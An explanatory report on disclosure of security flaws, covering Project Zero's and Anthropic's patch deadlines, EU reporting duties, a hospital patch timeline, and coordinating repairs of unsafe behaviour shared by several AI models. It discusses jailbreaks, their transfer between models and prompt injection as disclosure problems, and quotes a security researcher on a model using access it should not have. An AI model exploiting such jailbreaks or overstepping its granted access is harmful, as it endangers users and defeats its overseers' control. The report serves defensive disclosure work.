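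Project Zero and Anthropic have announced shorter deadlines. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it publishes at the deadline whether or not a fix exists. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are high-severity or critical and 45 days otherwise. If a fix comes out, it will wait 30 days from then before publishing the full details.

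The two policies therefore treat users differently. The table shows how many days after the report the full details of a serious flaw would become public.

| Policy | No fix | Fix on day 5 | Fix on day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's old 90+30 policy | 90 | 35 | 58 |
| Project Zero now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
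| Anthropic from 1 January 2027 | 30 | 35 | 58 |

From 2028, users of software fixed on day 28 will have two days to install the fix before Project Zero publishes details of the flaw. Under Anthropic's policy, they would have 30 days. Attackers can often work out the flaw from the fix itself, so users may be at risk before the details are published, but publication still saves attackers work.

Both companies say the main reason for the change is that AI models make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the supplier is still working on it. Anthropic says it is seeing more of this, though neither article reports a rate. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), describes ten unrelated researchers finding one flaw within six weeks. He adds that AI can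 turn a fix into a working attack in 30 minutes. Wiz's independent work on PHP is another example of rediscovery, but a few cases don't show how common it is.

How much a shorter deadline helps depends on the rate at which attackers find secret flaws. As an illustration, if attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a flaw, they have about a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 26% chance within 30 days. At 0.1% a day, these figures fall to 9% and 3%, so the shorter deadline reduces the risk by much less. At either rate, publishing on day 30 without a fix reveals the flaw to attackers. A short deadline is therefore useful mainly if it gets suppliers to finish the fix sooner.

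The PHP case can support either side. Maintainers knew about the underlying fault for two years without a deadline and didn't fix it, which suggests they needed more pressure. But after Calif found the attack, the fix took 71 days of urgent work. If Calif had reported the flaw on the day it found it and applied a 30-day deadline, the details would have come out on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix. A 60-day deadline would also have expired before the fix, on 10 October.

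Anthropic's policy has exceptions that could help in such cases. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that need changes to a technical standard. If attackers are already using a flaw, it keeps its existing seven-day deadline. It will also ask an outside coordinator for help after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. Anthropic has just given maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit, which suggests it knows its deadlines will be hard to meet.

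Project Zero's Willis (2025) described a different way to put pressure on suppliers. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero announced that it had found a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the supplier. It named the supplier and product and gave the deadline, but no technical details. An organisation further down the chain, such as the hospital's cloud host, could then ask the supplier when to expect a fix. But attackers also learn from the announcement which product is worth searching, and searching has become much easier since then.

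### What maintainers object to

Maintainers do most of the extra work. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned in ITPro's report that shorter deadlines could make them "burn out and give up". Some suppliers have told Google that a tight deadline makes them fix the reported flaw before a more serious one. This objection is hard to dismiss, because a deadline depends on when the flaw was reported, not on how dangerous it is compared with everything else the team has to do.

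Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteers were already fast enough. Every flaw her team had reported to a volunteer project in 2026 took less than 30 days to fix, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for reports from Project Zero, whose researchers are experienced and presumably write clearly. It is weaker evidence for a project that gets dozens of reports of mixed quality in the same month. The number of genuine flaws is a problem too. The Hacker News reports that HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, paused its Internet Bug Bounty programme in March 2026 because flaws were being found faster than open-source maintainers could deal with them.

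People who report flaws can reduce the burden by doing more of the work themselves. In a discussion among open-source developers, Lucas Holt asked people who find a flaw with AI to have the AI write a possible fix too. Anthropic says it will send a patch or a temporary workaround where it can. Its new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

Public AI services create another problem for embargoes, one that older guidance didn't anticipate. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to the oss-sec mailing list, describes maintainers of large projects who paste embargoed reports into these services to cope with the volume. Some rely on the tools so much that they resist being told not to use them on secret flaws. Pasting a report into such a service gives another company a copy, under whatever terms the service has.

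Stanley therefore considers making some reports public as soon as they arrive. More people could then help with the fix, and little secrecy would be lost if others were finding the same flaw with the same AI service anyway. This seems reasonable for a minor flaw that many people have reported, but publishing the PHP flaw immediately would have left most of the web open to attack for ten weeks.

Faster releases also leave less time for testing. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that large companies can no longer test patches as thoroughly as they used to (*'Tech debt coming due'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). He compared a 1% risk of breaking something with an attack that could cost $50 million. To decide, a company would also need to know how likely that attack is and how much the breakage would cost. Daniel says that attackers have historically exploited only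 5% or 6% of flaws, and that he sees no sign of this share rising.

### Pooling reports in a clearinghouse

If ten researchers report the same flaw, the same few maintainers have to handle all ten reports. A clearinghouse, or shared office, would collect reports from many finders, merge the duplicates, and send maintainers one checked report per flaw, ideally with a fix. It could also keep the list of who gets early notice of a flaw, so that small projects don't have to draw one up during an emergency.

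The code-sharing site GitHub already does some of this work but struggles to keep up. OpenUK, a British non-profit that promotes open technology, reports that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed security advisories in May 2026. It was making over 6,000 decisions a month on advisories, but still received more reports and requests than it could review. The number of reports won't fall soon, as Anthropic has estimated that its tools alone found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

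A clearinghouse is also a very attractive target for attackers. Suppose 500 unfixed flaws are spread evenly over ten offices, and each office has a 2% chance a year of a break-in. The chance that at least one office loses its 50 flaws is about 18%. If a single office holds all 500, with the same 2% chance, a break-in is much less likely but exposes all of them. The average number of stolen flaws is ten a year in both cases, but many organisations could cope with 50 urgent fixes in a month, while few could cope with 500. A clearinghouse can limit the damage by deleting working attacks once the maintainers have used them, and by encrypting each project's reports with a separate key.

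Whoever runs the office also decides who gets help first. OpenUK warns that companies responding to AI-found flaws already restrict access to tools and fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI limit who can use their most capable models for security work, and some fixes go to subscribers or members, for example through IBM's Lightwell. Limiting access to the best tools for finding flaws is reasonable because it helps keep them from attackers. Restricting fixes is harder to justify, because a subscriber's early fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, who will use it against everyone still without the fix.

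In the PHP case, OpenAI supplied the model that found a flaw, helped to bring in governments and other companies, and then proposed rules for future cases. According to ITHome's *影响约 70% 网站*, it also promised $1 billion for subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources, which might well benefit the hospital. But a process that depends on one company's models and contacts would run into problems if that company had to suspend a model, as Anthropic did in June, or if the flaw were in its own products. Leaving the final decision to maintainers is a partial safeguard, as long as they have enough staff to disagree with the company.

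### What EU law requires suppliers to report

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but the EU now requires some reports. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has obliged manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform.

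| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. A flaw that a researcher reports privately doesn't trigger these deadlines if nobody has exploited it, so an ordinary embargo can continue. If attacks begin during the embargo, the manufacturer has to send the early warning even without a fix. The national team can delay passing the information to other countries for security reasons, including an ongoing coordinated disclosure, but each report still adds to the number of people who know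 about the flaw.

The Act won't cover everyone in the hospital's chain. The hospital only uses the software, so it has no duty to report as a manufacturer. Volunteers who publish free software without selling it are mostly outside the Act. Products under the EU's medical device rules are exempt, and the assistant could be one of them. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers that find a flaw in a component will also have to report it to whoever maintains that component. The software firm should therefore check whether it counts as a manufacturer. It should also agree with the cloud host on which of them would start the 24-hour reporting period, since the host is more likely to notice an attack overnight.

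### A timeline for the hospital's suppliers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the maintainers of the serving software need five days to write a fix. The cloud host needs seven days to test it, the software firm ten, and the hospital 14. If each waits for the one before, the hospital finishes on day 36. If they all get the draft fix on day 5 and test it at the same time, the hospital still finishes last, but on day 19. They need about two more days to confirm that the final version behaves like the draft.

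| Work | Time needed | One after another | At the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers write the fix | 5 days | Days 0 to 5 | Days 0 to 5 |
| Cloud host tests it | 7 days | Days 5 to 12 | Days 5 to 12 |
| Software firm tests it | 10 days | Days 12 to 22 | Days 5 to 15 |
| Hospital tests it | 14 days | Days 22 to 36 | Days 5 to 19 |
| Everyone confirms the final version | About 2 days | Not needed | Days 19 to 21 |

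Early access would do more than save 15 days, because it would also give attackers less time to study the fix before it is installed. Without early access, the maintainers would publish the fix on day 5, and attackers could study it for 31 days before the hospital finished testing. With early access, the maintainers would publish on day 21, and the host could install the fix that day. Only the early-access timeline fits within a 30-day deadline.

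Organisations that test at the same time are testing a draft that may still change. If the host finds a fault on day 10 and the maintainers change the fix that day, the hospital might have to start its 14 days again. It would then finish on day 24, and the chain would be ready on day 26, which is still ten days sooner than if the organisations worked in turn.

Early access increases the risk of a leak. The hospital's chain is only one of many, so the maintainers might brief 20 organisations. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 organisations, it would be 63%. If each of the 20 passed the warning on to one more organisation, the chance would rise from 18% to 33%.

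Briefing fewer organisations at the start makes a leak much less likely. Suppose each organisation's 1% risk of leaking builds up evenly over the 16 days between the draft and publication. The maintainers could brief the five organisations that need the most time on day 5 and the other 15 only for the last four days. Each of those 15 would then have a 0.25% chance of leaking, and the total risk would fall from 18% to about 8%. OpenAI proposes roughly this in its second and fourth stages, though it would also give weight to an organisation's role in protecting others.

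A leak wouldn't waste all the preparation. If someone revealed the flaw on day 13, the maintainers could publish the fix at once, as PHP's maintainers did a day early. By then the host would have finished its tests, the firm would have done eight of its ten days, and the hospital eight of its 14. All three would be better off than on day 5 of the other timeline, when only the maintainers had seen the fix.

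The embargo also leaves organisations outside it exposed for longer. A clinic that runs the same software and installs updates without testing could have been safe on day 5, but must wait until day 21. If attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding the flaw independently, they have a 15% chance of finding it in those 16 days. Together with the 18% risk of a leak, the chance that the flaw gets out before publication is about 30%. The maintainers are making the clinic wait mainly for the benefit of organisations with slow tests.

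For this reason, the hospital has some responsibility to shorten its 14 days. If it could finish in 10 days, the whole chain would be ready on day 17, and everyone else would get the fix four days sooner. It could save most of that time through preparation, such as naming the people who may see embargoed information, keeping a test copy of the assistant running, and booking nurses to mark answers as soon as a draft arrives.

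## When several suppliers' models share the same unsafe behaviour

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the hospital's AI assistant tells patients who have missed a dose of a blood thinner to take two tablets next time. She asks two other companies' chatbots the same question and gets the same advice. Three developers now have to change three different models, and nobody is in charge of whatever the models have in common. If the cause were instead a flaw in a shared software library, its maintainers could write one fix for everyone to install.

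### Why the software routine fits badly

A software advisory usually names the faulty component, the affected versions and the version that contains the fix. The pharmacist can supply little of this information about her finding, because no line of code produces the advice. The three models may have learned it from similar text or for unrelated reasons, and their developers may never find out which.

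The affected versions are hard to list because the same snapshot can give safe advice with one system prompt and dangerous advice with another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

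Developers also have no agreed test for whether an unsafe behaviour is fixed. If the share of dangerous answers falls from 12% to 1%, one developer may close the case while another keeps working. Both figures depend on how the questions are worded and which judge scores the answers.

The repairs would differ too. One developer might reword a system prompt in an evening, another might add a filter, and a third might spend weeks retraining. A common release date would make patients who use the first developer's model wait for the slowest repair. Software suppliers accept such a wait to keep a flaw from attackers, but patients ask the pharmacist's question innocently, so keeping the flaw secret protects nobody. Each developer should therefore repair its model as soon as it can. Jailbreaks are different because people look for them on purpose and, when one works on one supplier's model, can try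 it on the others.

Some weaknesses carry over from one model to another. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found across 20 open-weight models that this is more likely when two models represent ordinary inputs in similar ways. A coordinator could compare models' representations to decide whom to warn first, but for closed models, only the developers could make these comparisons for their own systems.

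### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

A CVE number would at least give the three developers a common name for the problem. The CVE Program, which issues these numbers, doesn't exclude AI. Its *CNA Workshop 2024 Meeting Notes* (2024) list "technology-neutral assignments" among the biggest rule changes, with the comment "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

Deciding which AI flaws qualify has been harder. The programme's AI working group asked its members which specific cases should get a number, and the CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group has also drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the draft covers problems such as prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains hostile instructions, and model files that run code when loaded. The group told the board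 that most issues arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves.

On that view, the double-dose advice probably couldn't get a number, but an appointment tool that shows one patient another's records could, because the software firm can name the product, the version and the fix.

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* is a thought experiment about what would happen if machine learning flaws were given CVE numbers, whether the flaw is in a training algorithm or in a particular model. Choosing between the two is difficult because a number for an algorithm could apply to nearly every model trained with it, which tells the hospital very little, while a number for each model would mean a new one for every fine-tuned copy. The paper also finds no clear line of communication between the academics who know about flaws in algorithms and the people who run systems that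 use them. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it unclear whether the CVE programme adequately captures even the AI flaws already on its list.

### Proposals for telling every supplier

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose an equivalent of cybersecurity's coordinated disclosure for flaws in AI models. They note that cybersecurity has developed its practices over 30 years but has little precedent for judging the impact of a flaw in a machine-learning model.

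*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* describes how a disclosure centre could pass reports on. Organisations would subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency would receive every report with consequences for cybersecurity. The software firm could subscribe to the names of its main model and its filter. This would help with the pharmacist's finding only if someone had tagged her report with all three models, but she might have tried just one.

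Longpre and colleagues have built a tool for reporting flaws that several suppliers' models share. They first compared 12 existing reporting channels, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the channels accepted anonymous reports. Eight involved some coordination with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Someone who found a flaw in several models therefore had to fill in several forms.

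With FLARE-AI, the reporter fills in one form and chooses who receives it. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the models named in it.

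The form accepts reports of any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident. Longpre and colleagues credit this scope to an earlier 2025 paper with the same lead author. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The double-dose advice would count as a flaw even though nobody attacked the model.

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't manage the response to them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would also grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers at once under a limited embargo, and help them share fixes. Afterwards it would credit the finder, pay them with money from developers, and publish how long each model took to fix.

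Much of this resembles what CERT/CC already does for software. CERT/CC's guide suggests that this experience partly carries over to AI, since many of the disclosure problems CERT/CC first listed for internet-connected devices also affect AI systems. Longpre and colleagues say that CERT/CC has begun to handle AI flaws but that few AI researchers know about it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FLARE-AI can send reports straight into CERT/CC's coordination process.

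### Objections

Easier reporting means more reports for people who are already busy. Participants at a July 2026 conference said that their vulnerability workloads had risen sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Longpre and colleagues reply that their opening questions and standard format make each report quicker to assess, but that doesn't reduce the number of reports. A clearinghouse could merge duplicates, which FLARE-AI can't do because it keeps no central store of reports.

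People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A model may be right to tell someone who missed a contraceptive pill to take two in one day, so a supplier could reasonably reject a report that treats every double dose as an error. Longpre and colleagues admit that their categories reflect particular views of risk that others may dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

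Developers usually grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade low. A common scale would help. Anthropic published an early draft of one when it brought Fable 5 back, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since released another. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's scale gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first score matters most, and it is zero for a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools. This makes sense for cyberattacks, which the scale was designed for, but the scale can't show how dangerous bad advice about tablets is, because such advice adds nothing to an attacker's abilities. The Forum is taking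 comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

The legal objection is that researchers can get into trouble for looking for unsafe behaviour. Developers' usage policies forbid people to seek harmful outputs, and the promises not to sue that protect security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. They want agreements that keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but allow warnings to governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes close to this, since anyone can submit a report without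 signing a non-disclosure agreement and can report the same jailbreak elsewhere.

Suppliers also have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them later. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak with very dangerous results and received only an automatic reply. This is one case, reported by the sender, and it doesn't show why nobody answered.

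The last objection is that shared reports could help attackers, and it is strongest for a jailbreak that works on several models. FLARE-AI has no central store for attackers to target, but every recipient still gets a copy and could leak it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse check submitters' identities. They also argue that lacking a good reporting channel is itself risky, because frustrated researchers publish jailbreaks openly and malicious ones may sell them. The sensible compromise is to decide case by case who receives each report. A report that attackers could use should go only to a few suppliers who can act on it, while the double-dose report can go to everyone.

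### What exists now

Developers share safety and security information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into their systems, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing their own models and improving their defences.

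In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such sharing, but the exchange is confidential, so the two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. The Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no figures for how many flaws members shared, how many they repaired or how long that took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the channel.

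The best outside confirmation that members use the Forum concerns a different problem, the copying of models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed sharing information through the Forum about companies that train copies on its models' answers. Such copying can produce models without safeguards, but it also costs the developers money, so their cooperation here is weak evidence that they would work as hard on bad medical advice.

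In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre for AI security, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director's office. By February 2026 it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and a CISA official knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use the centres it already has. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this, but hospitals may well find it easier to get AI warnings from a source they already use. CISA (2025) has also published a voluntary playbook for sharing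 information about AI security.

The White House has moved faster on software flaws than on unsafe behaviour in AI models. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon in which government and industry engineers check flaws, set priorities and work on fixes. Although it is called an AI clearinghouse, it handles software flaws that AI has found, not the behaviour of AI models (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*).

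In August 2026, a group of more than 120 organisations led by NVIDIA published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He is right about the identifier, but suppliers can often change the model's behaviour or restrict its access without a patch in the usual sense. SAFE also plans to publish reusable tests, which would let other organisations check whether they have the same problem.

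Developers may also have to report serious incidents to authorities. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and one version includes reporting deadlines based on the severity of the incident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York has passed a similar law. These reports generally go from a company to an authority, so a report about one model may never reach the developer of another. The Forum wants voluntary sharing kept separate from these duties, because companies would share less if every early warning could become an official report.

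The table shows how far each channel has got, and judges whether it would carry the pharmacist's report.

| Channel | Status | Would it carry the double-dose report? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Operating; members report benefits without figures | Probably not, because it concentrates on large-scale risks |
| FLARE-AI | Released at an early stage; effect on repairs not measured | Yes, if the developers accept the report |
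| SAFE | Proposed | Unlikely, unless it counts as a security incident |
| AI-ISAC | Announced; unfinished in February 2026 | Unlikely, because its subject is security threats |
| Gold Eagle | Launched in July 2026 | No |
| Incident reports to authorities | Required of some developers | Perhaps after serious harm, but not to the other developers |

None of these channels has published evidence that it got the same behaviour repaired at several suppliers.

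### A sketch of a joint repair

The procedure below is a sketch with invented numbers.

The pharmacist sends one report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which confirms the behaviour on all three models. Because secrecy has no benefit here, the coordinator warns hospitals the same day. While they wait for a fix, the hospitals can add a rule about missed doses to their own system prompts.

A panel of pharmacists writes 600 questions. The suppliers get 200 as examples, and the coordinator keeps the other 400 secret. In 300 of the secret questions, doubling the dose would be dangerous. In the other 100, taking two tablets is correct, as with some missed contraceptive pills. Before anyone starts work, the suppliers agree that a repair passes if it leaves at most three dangerous answers and adds at most five errors on the 100 questions where two tablets is correct.

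Each supplier repairs its model in its own way. The coordinator then tests the old and new versions together, using one judge model for all three suppliers, and pharmacists check every answer that the judge marks as dangerous. If the coordinator tested the old version before the repair, the supplier of a hosted model could see the secret questions and tune its repair to them. The supplier therefore has to keep the old version available until the test.

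| Supplier | Repair | Dangerous answers out of 300 | Errors in 100 valid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retrains the model | 36 before, 3 after | 4 before, 5 after |
| B | Adds a filter | 27 before, 0 after | 3 before, 30 after |
| C | Rewords its chatbot's system prompt | 45 before, 18 after | 4 before, 4 after |

Only supplier A passes. Supplier B's filter has eliminated the dangerous answers but now blocks many people who need to take two tablets. Supplier C's model still gives dangerous advice 6% of the time. C's fix, a prompt written for its own chatbot, may not help the hospital at all, because it may not apply to products that reach the model through the API.

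The suppliers then send the organisations that use their models a notice, which should include the results, the side effects, and the exact names and dates of the changed versions. Customers pinned to a snapshot would get supplier A's repair only by moving to a new one, which calls for a full retest. Supplier B's filter could reach them overnight, and they would need to check that it hadn't blocked their urgent messages.

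The step most likely to fail is publishing each supplier's results before and after the repair. Coordinators already know how to contact several suppliers, and pharmacists can write the questions. But a supplier that publishes a result such as "36 of 300" gives lawyers and competitors a figure to use against it, and even the Forum's members don't publish totals for what they share. The coordinator could test hosted models without the suppliers' help and publish the results itself, but some developers' terms restrict benchmarking, and the coordinator would also need access to the old versions to measure the change.

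If the suppliers refused to publish, the coordinator could still give hospitals a set of questions to put to their own assistants. Each hospital would learn whether its assistant, with its own prompt and filter, still tells patients to double a dose, but not whether another supplier's model would be safer.
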